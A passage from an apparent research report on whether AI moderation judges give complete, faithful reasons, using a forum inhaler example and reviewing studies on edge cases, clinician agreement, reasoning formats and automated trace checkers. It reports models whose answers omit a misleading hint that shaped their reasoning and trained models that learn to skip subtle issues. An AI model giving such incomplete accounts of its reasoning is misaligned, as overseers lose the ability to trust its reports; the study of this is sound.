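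Their standard is stricter than Arunkumar's, which may account for some of the difference. A trace can fail by citing the wrong rule or leaving out a condition that the decision did not need. If a model rejects a late insurance claim and overlooks the insurer's waiver of the deadline, its trace also counts as incomplete, although it gives a bad reason rather than omitting one. The models' task was also harder, because they had to work out which conditions were met before listing them. An explaining model that starts from the answer "refused" can search the rules for causes, whereas a judge that has found a phone number already has its verdict. An instruction to be thorough may not be enough to make that judge work out what "trading" means.

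## Incomplete traces on edge cases

A judge that stops at the phone number leaves out whether Rule A also applies and what it takes "trading" to mean. On other edge cases, other things go missing. What a complete trace has to contain depends on what makes the case hard:

| Kind of edge case | Example on the forum | What a complete trace would state |
|---|---|---|
| Near tie | The judge must pick the better of two replies that are about equally helpful | That they are about equal, and what tipped the choice |
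| Undetermined by the rule | A member gives away inhalers and leaves no phone number | Which reading of "trading" the judge adopted |
| Several sufficient reasons | A member sells antibiotics and gives a phone number | Both rules |
| Unforeseen by the rule's author | A member shares a template for forging prescriptions | That neither rule covers this, and what the judge relied on instead |

One post can belong in more than one row, as the post about the uncle's inhalers does.

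### Near ties

When two replies are about equally good, their merits cannot fully explain why the judge chose one over the other. The choice may have depended on a small advantage, the order of the replies, or chance. If the judge cites the winner's clarity as its reason, the losing reply may be just as clear.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges on pairs of answers. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B changed 32%. Some of these verdicts might have changed on a second run even with the answers in the same order. In those cases, an explanation that listed only the answers' merits would still be incomplete, because chance decided the verdict.

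The problem remains when the judge can declare a tie. Zhao and colleagues, who allowed ties, interpret them differently depending on the pair. If both answers have the same content, a tie suggests the judge ignored their presentation. If one answer gives moderately fuller support for its conclusion, a tie means the judge missed a real difference. On a borderline pair, a tie may be right. The verdict is the same in each case, so the trace has to show whether the judge found no differences or found some that cancelled out.

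Near ties are probably more common when quality is a matter of taste, which might partly explain why judges acknowledged the swapped labels less often on creative writing.

### Cases that the rule leaves undetermined

A rule can fail to settle a case because a word is unclear or because a fact is missing. For example, the rule may not make clear whether a gift counts as trading, or the judge may have no information on whether this inhaler needs a prescription where the member lives. A judge that returns a verdict in either case has assumed an answer, and a complete trace would state the assumption.

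A judge can do this only if it recognises that the case is open. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise such cases. It paired 2,166 posts, each containing a picture and text, with rules drawn from the public policies of platforms such as Meta, YouTube and Reddit. Experts marked 918 posts as decidable and the other 1,248 as underdetermined because their outcome depended on the audience or the post's purpose. A picture of an injury, for example, may be acceptable in a medical lesson but not elsewhere. Ten models then had to sort the posts into the two groups.

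The best model scored 64.5 on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two groups, while human experts scored 88.9. The three large models recognised decidable posts more often than underdetermined ones, and Gemini 3.1 treated nearly everything as decidable:

| Model | Decidable posts recognised | Underdetermined posts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 90–92% | 4–13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78–83% | 14–34% |
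| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76–79% | 33–54% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 17–47% | 88–94% |

The ranges cover three policy areas: nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury. InternVL, a small open model, made the opposite mistake and labelled most decidable posts underdetermined, so its high figure in the last column does not show good judgment.

The prompt told the models not to answer "underdetermined" merely because information could in theory be missing. The large models may have applied this instruction too broadly, although the experts had the same instructions. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may do better.

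Lu and colleagues also tried giving the models the policy split into separate conditions, with the relations between them spelled out. This raised scores by at most 5.5 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.8. Asking the models to consider whether the policy had several conditions, and how these interacted, changed scores by between −4.4 and +2.2 points. So a forum can't count on fixing this problem by telling its judge to think about whether the rule is clear.

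The benchmark is more about missing facts than unclear words. Experts removed posts that were still ambiguous after review, and these might well have included a post whose verdict depends on the meaning of "trading". Still, the failure that the benchmark measures would produce incomplete traces. A judge that treats an open case as settled will write "inhalers are prescription medicines" as though this were a fact about the post, and the trace will look like one for a clear case.

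### Cases with several sufficient reasons

Arunkumar's refusals became harder to explain usefully as the number of reasons for them grew. One possible cause is the way language models produce lists. In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 models label texts that could have several labels, such as tweets expressing more than one emotion. At each step, they recorded the probability the model gave every label.

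The models usually put nearly all the probability on one label and almost none on the rest, including labels they later added. On the tweets, models that continued the list skipped the second most probable label between 48% and 69% of the time, and most labels skipped this way never appeared at all. The probabilities also did little to predict whether the model was about to stop. *Koa-decision* (2026) treats this suppression of the other labels as a known problem and avoids it by reading the probabilities of all labels in a single step instead of having the model write a list.

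This suggests how a judge could write "Rule B", give Rule A almost no weight at that moment, and then finish. It is only an analogy, because a trace is not a list of labels. Ma and colleagues also found that the models gave several labels about as often as the examples in the prompt did. If the forum's prompt contains sample traces that each cite one rule, the judge will probably cite one rule too.

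The models may also fail to identify when two rules apply separately. Lu and colleagues asked their models how the parts of a policy relate to one another. One possible answer was "independent", meaning that both parts matter and neither affects the other, as with Rules A and B. Six of the seven smaller models scored zero on this relation, while the three large ones scored between 49 and 53.

### Which rules models cite when they disagree

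The rules a judge cites can reveal how it interprets a policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) divided the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky into 177 rules and gave it to models. For each of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, each model returned a label, a short justification and supporting excerpts from the policy.

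When two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, gave a post the same label, they also tended to cite the same rules. Ranking the rules by how often each model cited them gave a correlation of 0.82 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean they were identical. When the models' labels differed, the correlation fell to 0.58. For Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5, it fell from 0.87 to 0.48.

Part of this drop is unavoidable, since a model that labels a picture "porn" will cite the definition of porn. The disagreements over rudeness are more informative. When Gemma 4 called a post rude and Qwen3.5 called it safe, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of "rude", and Qwen3.5 more often cited the exceptions. A complete trace for such a post would include the definition, the exception and the reason one prevailed. A moderator who saw only one model's justification would see a real rule quoted correctly, and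 might not suspect that another rule supported the opposite verdict.

Two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision in these disagreements, and their agreement was only 0.27 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On posts that one model called rude and the other safe, they agreed 60% of the time about which model had better support from the policy, but only 40% of the time about which decision was better.

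Sometimes both models' labels were defensible. Gemma 4 labelled a crude post about Christ "intolerance" because it targeted Christians, and Qwen3.5 labelled it "rude" because of the language. One of the two reviewers accepted both decisions. On that reviewer's view, the post broke two rules and each model applied a different one.

Majumdar and colleagues also report that neither open model ever cited 40.1% of the rules. This is weaker evidence of incompleteness than it sounds, because many of the rules had little chance to apply. The policy covers matters such as copyright and ban evasion, while the posts came from nine categories such as nudity, threats and self-harm. The correlations are limited too, because they compare totals over many posts and do not show whether two models cited the same rule for the same post.

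### Cases that nobody foresaw

Rule A bans trading in prescription medicines. Its wording doesn't cover a template for forging prescriptions, which is not a medicine, though whoever wrote the rule would probably want the template removed. The forum's judge has to answer "violation" or "no violation", and it can justify "violation" by writing that the template facilitates trading. A complete trace would include the fact that the judge extended the rule beyond its wording to serve the rule's purpose.

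This omission matters to whoever maintains the rules. According to *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), large platforms give frontline reviewers black-and-white policies that leave as little as possible to personal judgment, and these policies grow as policy teams try to account for new edge cases. Specialist teams can use discretion, but they have time for only a tiny fraction of decisions. (Chakrabarti and Willner work for Zentropi, which makes a content-labelling model.)

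A judge model does the work of a frontline reviewer, so its traces are one of the few places where a gap in the rules could show up. If the trace describes the forged prescription as an ordinary breach of Rule A, nobody will think of adding a rule about forgery. The output format can make this more likely. The forum's two labels give a model no way to record that the rules are missing something, whereas Majumdar and colleagues gave their models a label for posts that violate the policy but fit none of the named categories.

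### Traces cut short or never written

A trace can also be incomplete because a length limit cut it off, which will affect edge cases most if they take longer to reason about. In one set of tests, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b produced about 200 tokens per example on its lowest reasoning setting and about 1,600 on its highest. A forum that used the highest setting with a limit of 1,000 tokens would cut off many of its traces.

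Whether anyone notices that a trace was cut off depends on the order of the output. If the trace comes first, the forum gets no verdict and knows that something went wrong. If the verdict comes first, the forum loses only the end of the rationale, where a second reason would most likely be. The software might also stop the reasoning at the limit and then ask for a verdict, which would look normal but rest on incomplete reasoning. Asking for brevity can have a similar effect. Lu and colleagues' prompt, for instance, asked for a "short key reason", which leaves little room for a second one.

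The visible answer can also omit content that appears in the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an open reasoning model. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not. The reverse happened in 0.5%. The study searched for keywords, so a "mention" doesn't necessarily mean the model admitted that the hint mattered. A moderator who sees only the answer would miss a good deal of what the model wrote in its reasoning.

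Some judges are designed to skip the reasoning to save time. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which also measured the gpt-oss-safeguard traces, presents one such judge from the bank Capital One. AdaGuard receives a text and a list of rules, and predicts for each rule whether the decision will be easy or hard. It writes a trace before the verdict if it predicts "hard", and gives only the verdict if it predicts "easy".

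To teach AdaGuard the difference, Kazemi Rad and colleagues labelled each pair of text and rule easy or hard based on how often three models agreed on the verdict. During training, AdaGuard lost 1.5 points for skipping the reasoning on a pair labelled hard and 1 point for reasoning about a pair it had itself classified as easy. It also lost 1.5 points for outputs that were unreadable or far too long.

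On new rules, the version of AdaGuard built on Google's small Gemma4-E4B model wrote traces for 31.8% of pairs. Its F1 score was 90.0 on easy pairs and 63.5 on hard ones. About 31% of the test pairs were hard, so it wrote roughly as many traces as there were hard pairs, but not necessarily for those pairs. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, 307 of them hard, it could write traces for 250 hard pairs and 68 easy ones. That would still be 318 traces, but 57 hard pairs would have none.

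If AdaGuard treats the uncle's post as an easy case under Rule A, the moderator gets "violation" with no explanation. In one respect this is better than a trace about the phone number, because the moderator can see that the explanation is missing. AdaGuard also gives a separate verdict on each rule, so the moderator would at least learn that Rule A was a problem. But nothing would show that the verdict depended on the meaning of "trading".

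The training makes some mistakes of this kind likely. If all three models treat gifts as "trading", they will agree, and the post will count as easy even if people might disagree about it. The training then rewards AdaGuard for not explaining this assumption. Agreement among models is limited evidence that a post is easy, since they may make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that a majority vote of several judges was not reliably better than a single judge, because their errors were not independent.

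The rewards also favour reasoning that changes the verdict. During training, a trace that corrected a wrong verdict earned 1.5 points before an adjustment for quality. A trace earned 0.8 if the pair was easy and the verdict would have been right anyway. This makes sense if the reasoning is meant to improve accuracy, but a member who wants to know why the post came down needs an explanation even if the reasoning didn't change the verdict.

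Accuracy figures may not show that traces are missing. After the first stage of training, in which the model imitated examples, the share of pairs with a trace fell from 21.9% to 0.4%, even though the examples included traces for hard pairs. The model's F1 score rose from 74.8 to 76.5 over the same stage.

### Why an average misleads

An overall rate of complete traces has the same weakness. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 5% of the forum's cases are edge cases, and that traces are complete in 98% of clear cases and 60% of edge cases. The overall rate is:

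0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%

Members seldom appeal when the case against them is clear. If 80% of appeals concern edge cases, the rate among appeals is:

0.20 × 98% + 0.80 × 60% = 67.6%

The forum could accurately report that 96% of its traces are complete, even though about a third of the members who appealed had received an incomplete one. If completeness on edge cases fell from 60% to 20%, the overall rate would drop only to 94.1%.

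A random audit is unlikely to detect the problem. A sample of 200 traces would hold about ten edge cases, of which about six would be complete. With so few cases, the true share of complete edge-case traces could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 31% to 83%. The forum would have to read about 2,000 random traces to find 100 edge cases. It could audit appeals instead, since 200 appeals would hold about 160 edge cases. But members may be more likely to appeal when the explanation is poor, so auditing appeals could make the traces look worse than they are.

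Some evidence supports the assumption that edge cases are rare overall but common in some places. The two annotators who labelled Majumdar and colleagues' posts initially disagreed on 31 of 1,000 random posts and on 163 of the 1,000 that Bluesky had already moderated. Not all of these disagreements were edge cases, since the annotators settled 21 of the 31 through discussion.

### Measuring completeness against difficulty

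Few studies compare how complete traces are on clear and unclear cases, and some that might have made this comparison did not control for difficulty. For example, *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) counted how often models reported using hints, but it used different questions in different conditions and acknowledges that their difficulty may have affected its comparisons.

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. It converted 24,406 Korean court judgments into trees of issues. The claim is at the top of each tree, for example that an insurer must pay. The questions it depends on are below it, such as whether the death was an accident, and further questions are below those. Models were given the facts and asked to identify the possible issues and predict the court's order. Another model then checked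 which of the court's issues each trace mentioned.

Coverage generally fell as the number of issues in a case rose. It also fell quickly with depth, so models that found the main question often missed the smaller ones beneath it. In the forum's case, whether Rule A applies is the main question, and whether "trading" includes gifts is the smaller one. True coverage may be lower than reported, because the checking model tended to credit traces with issues that lawyers thought they had missed.

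This fits the idea that traces are less complete on hard cases, but doesn't establish it. A trace of a given length covers a smaller share of a longer list of issues, however hard the issues are. The issues are also the court's, so a model might omit one that played no part in its own prediction. And Lee and colleagues excluded cases in which the outcome was at the judge's discretion, which removed many of the cases the law doesn't settle.

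They also trained a small model with rewards for predicting the order, mentioning the issues and resolving them correctly. It became more accurate but mentioned fewer issues. In their analysis of other models' traces, resolving a smaller issue wrongly harmed the larger conclusion more than leaving it out. They therefore suggest that the trained model learned to avoid subtle issues. If AI judges learn to do the same, their traces will omit the questions that make a case hard.

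A better test would identify edge cases without looking at the traces. The forum could run its judge 20 times on each of 4,000 posts. Five people would label the same posts from the written rules, without seeing the judge's output, and then discuss their disagreements to correct careless mistakes. A post is a clear case if the judge's verdicts are consistent and the people agree. If the judge's verdicts vary but the people agree, the judge is probably unreliable on that post, and the rule may be clear enough.

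The forum would then need a list of what a complete trace for each post must contain. Deleting the phone number, the inhalers or both would show which reasons are enough for the judge. The people who disagreed could point to the words they had read differently. Raters who did not know which group a post belonged to would check each trace against its list. The forum would compare posts with lists of equal length, to avoid the problem with the court cases.

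If the true rates were 90% for clear cases and 80% for edge cases, about 200 posts in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Edge cases make up 5% of posts, so the forum needs 4,000 posts to get 200 of them. The human labels would probably be the main expense. To save money, the forum might ask people only about posts on which the judge's verdicts vary, but it would then miss the posts on which people disagree and the judge gives the same verdict all 20 times. The judge's traces on those posts may never mention that the question is disputed.

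## How a judge's reasons compare with experts' and whether reviewers can use them

A judge can reach the same verdict as an expert for a different reason. Suppose a moderator removes the post about the inhalers because she thinks "trading" includes gifts, and the judge removes it because it includes a phone number. A test that compares only verdicts counts this as agreement. But if another member gives away inhalers and asks people to reply on the forum, the moderator will remove that post and the judge may leave it up.

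Such mismatches are easy to miss because verdicts can match by chance when there are few to choose from. Two people who each flagged a random half of the posts would agree on about half of them. Reasons seldom match by chance because there are many more possible reasons than verdicts.

To measure agreement on reasons, one can list those that the expert gave, *E*, and those that the judge gave, *J*. Then:

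recall = |*E* ∩ *J*| / |*E*|

precision = |*E* ∩ *J*| / |*J*|

Recall is the share of the expert's reasons that the judge also gave, and precision is the share of the judge's reasons that the expert also gave. For the inhaler post, both are 0. Recall alone is a weak measure, because a judge that cited every rule for every post would always score 1. Someone also has to decide whether two differently worded reasons are the same. For example, "The recipient has no prescription" and "Rule A covers gifts" might count as one reason or two.

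### Clinicians and judges

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares AI judges' reasons with experts' for medical advice. The judges read a chatbot's answer to a patient's question and decided whether the answer was incomplete, meaning that it left out something the patient needed to act safely. The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM-70B, a version of Llama with extra medical training. Each judge used three scoring schemes: a three-point scale for missing content, a five-point scale based on possible harm, and a checklist for the particular question. The prompts asked for an explanation first, then a score.

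The reference judgments came from two datasets. In MedExpert, clinicians listed the omissions in 540 answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, and rated how much harm each omission could do. In HealthBench, clinicians wrote criteria for a good answer to each question. DeLucia and colleagues used 1,281 of these questions and had GPT-4.1 decide which criteria each answer met, so the "clinician" verdicts for HealthBench come partly from a model.

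The judges were poor at the verdict itself. Their AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, excluding a setting where they used the same criteria as the reference. Clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

Even when the judge and the clinician reached the same verdict, their reasons often differed. When both called an answer incomplete, the judge's explanation covered the clinician's concerns fully in 24.6% of cases, partly in 45.2%, and not at all in 30.2%. When both called it complete, their reasons agreed fully in about 49% of cases and not at all in about 49%.

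In one example, a chatbot answered a question about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician scored the answer at 50% and the judge at 60%, so both marked it incomplete. The clinician objected that the answer did not warn against weights that could drop on the abdomen. The judge objected that it did not tell the patient when to stop and seek care, such as after painful contractions, or mention conditions that would rule out lifting, such as preeclampsia.

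If a program revised the answer to meet the judge's objections, it would add information about contractions and preeclampsia, but the warning about falling weights would still be missing, so the clinician would presumably mark the new answer incomplete too. The forum member who deletes the phone number and posts again faces much the same problem.

The judge's objections may still be reasonable, since another clinician might have raised them. DeLucia and colleagues do not report how often two clinicians name the same omission in the same answer, so it is hard to tell whether 24.6% is low. Zheng and colleagues could call GPT-4's agreement with people good because they knew how often people agreed with one another.

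The figure also depends on how DeLucia and colleagues counted. They used GPT-5 Mini to compare the explanations, although it was also one of the judges. The comparison measured only recall, so a judge that raised all of the clinician's concerns counted as agreeing fully even if it raised ten others, and one that raised two of the clinician's three concerns counted as agreeing partly. The explanations overlapped at least partly in about 70% of cases, so DeLucia and colleagues go too far when they conclude that most of the shared "incomplete" verdicts were coincidental.

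Some of the overlap may be artificial. In the HealthBench checklist setting, the judges worked from the clinicians' own criteria, which would tend to make their reasons more similar. DeLucia and colleagues say they excluded this setting from the comparison of reasons, but they report 27,135 comparisons, and excluding it would leave at most 23,472. If they did include it, the judges' reasons probably match the clinicians' less well than reported.

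Precision was probably worse than recall. In roughly 80% of the cases where a judge marked down an answer that the clinician had accepted, the problems it cited were unrelated to anything the clinician had noted. Most often, the judge had flagged extra information the patient did not need.

An expert and a judge can also name the same reason but disagree about how much it matters. When judges using the three-point scale passed an answer that the clinician had marked incomplete, 77% of their explanations showed no awareness of the clinician's concern. After DeLucia and colleagues added examples to the prompt and told the judges to search for omissions, the judges passed fewer incomplete answers. Among the explanations for those they still passed, the share showing no awareness fell to 49.9%, but the share in which the judges noticed the omission and treated it as minor rose by 27.3 percentage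 points. A comparison of only the reasons named would count these latter explanations as agreeing with the clinician.

### Faithful reasons that no expert shares

These figures don't measure whether the judges' explanations were faithful. The judge may have marked down the pregnancy answer for the reasons it gave, even though the clinician shared none of them. Similarly, if the forum judge that reacts to names of medicines gave that as its reason, its explanation would be faithful even if experts disagreed with it.

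Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) come close to demonstrating this with a real model in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a small language model for legal text, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in a case. LEGAL-BERT writes no reasoning, so two programs, MaRC and ISR, picked out the passages on which its prediction seemed to depend.

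Namazov and colleagues tested whether the prediction really did depend on them. Let *x* be the full text, *R* the passages, *x*∖*R* the text without them, and *p* the model's confidence in its original prediction. Then:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, *p*(*x*) − *p*(*R*))

comprehensiveness = max(0, *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*∖*R*))

Sufficiency is high if the model stays confident when it is given only the passages, and comprehensiveness is high if it loses confidence when they are removed. After an adjustment for how the model treats a blank document, MaRC scored 0.61 on sufficiency and 0.78 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for a method that assigned words random scores.

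A lawyer then read the passages, without the rest of the text, for ten cases in which the Court had found a violation. The lawyer judged whether the passages supported that outcome and whether they were enough to infer it. MaRC's passages failed both tests in seven cases and ISR's in nine. Many were fragments such as "the neighbours . 11 . on 5". A second lawyer, asked to pick passages from the same cases, chose whole paragraphs or long parts of them, but used fewer words in total than MaRC.

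MaRC scores well partly because it chooses passages by optimising much the same two quantities that the scores measure. It did less well on F1, which was 0.58 when LEGAL-BERT saw only MaRC's passages, 0.51 with the random method's passages and 0.77 with the full text. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that text can affect a model's confidence while meaning nothing to a lawyer, but weaker evidence that these passages were the model's actual reasons.

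The lawyers also disagreed about their own standard. Four legal experts labelled twelve pilot decisions over several rounds and met to settle their disagreements, including over when a passage "supports" a conclusion. Afterwards, they rated single passages from other cases. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.73 for MaRC's passages and only 0.53 for ISR's. They rejected more than nine passages in ten, and such lopsided ratings can give a low alpha even when people mostly agree. Namazov and colleagues dropped the ratings of single passages, and their main results rest on one lawyer's opinion.

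They also had three language models rate the passages, and one again reached the same verdict as the lawyer for a different reason. The lawyer answered that fragments from *Malayevy v. Russia* did not support a violation because they were random words. Gemma 2 gave the same answer in one run, but its reason was that the passages described a property dispute rather than interference with private or family life. Extracting whole sentences might resolve the lawyer's objection but would not resolve Gemma's, since it had treated the fragments as a coherent account of the case.

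### Checking a judge against raters' reasons

Netflix compares reasons as part of running its judges. The judges grade hundreds of thousands of short texts a week that tell members why Netflix is recommending a show. *Judges as a Lifecycle* describes the procedure, as of October 2026, in four phases. Netflix first defines the criteria and collects texts with labels and reasons from human raters. It then refines the judge's scoring instructions, deploys the judge, and monitors it for drift, which can lead to further tuning after a review.

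A second model checks whether the judge failed a text for the same reason as the raters. Suppose the raters fail a text because it gives away the ending, and the judge fails it because it is too long. The verdicts match, but the check marks the judge wrong, and whoever maintains the judge's instructions learns that they don't deal properly with spoilers. Without the check, the fault would surface only when a short text gave away an ending.

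The second model can make mistakes, as any automated trace checker can, and the raters' reasons may be incomplete. If the text is both too long and a spoiler, but the raters mentioned only the spoiler, the check penalises a judge that cites the length, even though that reason is valid. On the forum, if a moderator wrote only "phone number", a judge that cited only Rule A would look wrong. The check works best if raters list every reason that would be enough to justify the verdict.

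People also re-score about 300 items a week, at most about 0.15% of the texts. That is enough to track the verdicts, since the margin of error is about 3 points either way if the items are a random sample and the judge agrees with people on 90% of them. But like the forum's random audit, the sample contains few of the cases where reasons matter most, which here are the texts that fail. If a tenth of all texts fail, the sample would include about 30 of them a week, so Netflix would need several weeks of data to notice a moderate decline in how often the reasons match.

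Collecting reasons from raters takes longer than collecting labels, and many older datasets contain only labels. A developer can try to infer the missing reasons by having a model reason through each item several times and keeping the reasoning that reaches the raters' label. The developer can then train a judge on that reasoning or use it to write clearer instructions.

This may well bring the judge's verdicts closer to the raters', but it doesn't ensure that their reasons match. For the inhaler post, one line of reasoning can cite Rule A and another Rule B, and both end in "violation". The filter keeps both, even if every rater was thinking of the medicine. If the model generates reasoning about the phone number more easily, most of the remaining examples will cite only Rule B, and the judge will learn to do the same. Separate labels for each rule, or labels for a copy of the post without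 the phone number, would rule out many of the wrong reconstructions.

### What readers gain from a trace

A trace with the right reasons is useful to a moderator only if the moderator can follow it and spot its faults. Reasoning that helps a model can be hard for people to follow. Netflix found that longer rationales improved the scoring of another of its judges, which grades show synopses, but were harder to read, so it used tiered rationales. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), training on traces from DeepSeek-R1 improved models' accuracy the most, but people rated those traces the least comprehensible of the kinds tested.

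Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning. GPT-5 had answered questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and logic, and Lim and colleagues kept 27 questions that it had answered correctly in all six formats. They planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the traces. Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, then looked for errors, rated how far they would rely on the reasoning, and chose a favourite format:

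| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct traces | Located the planted error | Reliance, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Majority vote of five attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then steps | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| Reusable template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

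Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but check plain steps more accurately. The preference is slight, since 26% and 22% of 50 people are 13 and 11. The evidence on false alarms is equally weak. Each participant searched only one trace per format for errors, so 20.8% must mean five false alarms, and 7.7% one or two. The difference in locating errors between plain steps and a plan is large enough to take more seriously. These results modestly support having a forum ask its judge for ordinary numbered steps rather than an elaborate template.

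But the planted errors were false statements, which a reader can find by checking each line. The inhaler trace cites only Rule B and contains no false statement, so its reader would have to think of Rule A without a prompt from the text. Participants could report a missing step, but that was never the right answer, so the experiment does not show whether any format helps people notice an omission.

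Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning helps people who work with it. In a preregistered experiment, 559 people each solved ten logic problems in the style of the US law school admission test. The AI answered only five of the ten correctly, so participants could gain by checking its answers. One group saw only the AI's answer, another saw the answer with a summary of the reasoning, and the third saw the full trace first and had to press a button to reveal the answer.

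| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Fernandes and colleagues found that people who read a summary trusted the AI more than those who saw only its answer, but solved no more problems. They were also no better at telling which of their own answers were right. Participants' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 in both groups.

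The full trace appears to have done harm, but this result is less certain. The third group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5 provides only summaries. Fernandes and colleagues chose problems on which the two models did equally well, but the models may still have differed in how clearly they wrote or how persuasive their mistakes were. The comparison between summaries and bare answers avoids this problem because it used only GPT-5.

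Participants' comments suggest one explanation for the lack of benefit. About 35% of those who saw full traces and 28% of those who saw summaries described using the AI mainly as a source of answers. In the same groups, 21% and 29%, respectively, described working out their own answer before comparing it with the AI's. If moderators behave similarly, many will treat the trace as a reason to accept the verdict, and few will use it to look for mistakes.

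Neither Lim and colleagues nor Fernandes and colleagues tested people who review a judge's verdicts. Their participants worked on questions with one right answer, while a moderator compares a short post with a written rule, and in an edge case two verdicts may be defensible. The moderator's task could be easier in one respect, because the moderator can check whether the trace quotes the post and the rules correctly.

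*Seeing the reasoning* (2026) comes somewhat closer, because its 68 participants used a model's rationale to help them decide whether factual claims were true. Their trust and their confidence in their decisions rose when the rationale was correct and when it expressed certainty. Trusting a correct rationale more is reasonable, but the forum judge's trace about the phone number is correct and sounds certain, so a moderator might well trust it and never ask about the inhalers.

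Fernandes and colleagues suggest asking people for their own reasoning before showing them the model's. On the forum, a moderator would read the post and the two rules, write down which rules apply, and only then open the trace. A moderator who had already written "Rule A, if gifts count" would notice that the judge had not mentioned Rule A. The moderator probably has to write something down, because time to think may not be enough. Fernandes and colleagues hid the answer behind a button for one group so that people would think for themselves first, and that group solved the fewest problems.

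## Automatic checks of trace quality

A forum that handles thousands of posts a day cannot ask a moderator to write down the applicable rules before reading each trace, but it could have another model or a program grade the traces. This grader, called a trace checker, assesses the judge's trace rather than its verdict. Most trace checkers receive only the text of the post, the rules and whatever the judge wrote. They can test whether each step follows from the ones before it, whether a step is missing, and whether the trace supports the verdict.

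These checks cannot test whether the trace produced the verdict. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting unfaithful reasoning, describes this as "not directly observable". Researchers have to approximate it, for example by planting a decisive cue and checking whether the trace leaves it out, or by having experts audit traces. Judges that decide in different ways can write the same trace, such as the forum's trace about the phone number, and a checker that reads only that trace must give them all the same grade.

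Some papers use "faithful" for a property that a checker can test. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning faithful when its steps logically support the answer, and uses a language model to grade this. A trace can pass that test without having influenced the verdict. Failing it is more informative, because an argument that neither rule applies cannot have led the judge to "violation". When Rahman and colleagues trained small models on only eight maths problems, a Llama model learned the right answers faster than the Qwen models did, but its reasoning supported those answers much less often and it improved less on new problems. They conclude that it had memorised answers.

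### Planted errors and deleted steps

Mittal and Arike built C²-Faith to measure how well language models check reasoning. They drew on PRM800K, a dataset of model-written solutions to competition maths problems in which people had labelled each step. They kept 450 solutions in which the annotators had marked every step as correct and useful. The median solution had 13 steps.

To plant an error, they picked a random step from the middle of a solution (30% to 90% of the way through) and had a language model rewrite it so that it looked plausible but no longer followed. For example, "add 19x" became "subtract 19x", and "5! = 120" became "4! = 24", which is true but not what the solution needs at that point. To create gaps, they deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps at random, which removes one, three, four or six steps from a 13-step solution.

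GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini were the checkers. In the single-step task, the checker read the solution up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. In the whole-solution task, it read the full solution and gave the position of the first step that did not follow, or reported that every step followed. Mittal and Arike also ran both tasks on the original solutions to count false alarms.

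| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step: planted errors detected | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Single step: correct steps flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole solution: reported an error when there was one | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole solution: located the planted error exactly | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Whole solution: reported an error when there was none | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

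The high detection rates came with many false alarms. GPT-4.1 reported an error in 89% of the altered solutions, but also in 55% of the sound ones. If 50 of every 1,000 forum traces contained an invalid step, and o4-mini checked them as accurately as it checked the maths, it would flag about 47 of the faulty traces and 384 of the sound ones. Only about one flag in nine would be correct.

The prompts may cause some of these false alarms. As printed, they contain the solution but not the maths problem, so a checker might reasonably object to a step that uses a fact given only in the problem.

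When checkers reported an error in an altered solution, the step they identified was within two steps of the actual error 76% to 81% of the time, so a person could start reading there. They tended to pick a step before the error, perhaps because they stopped at the first one that looked suspicious.

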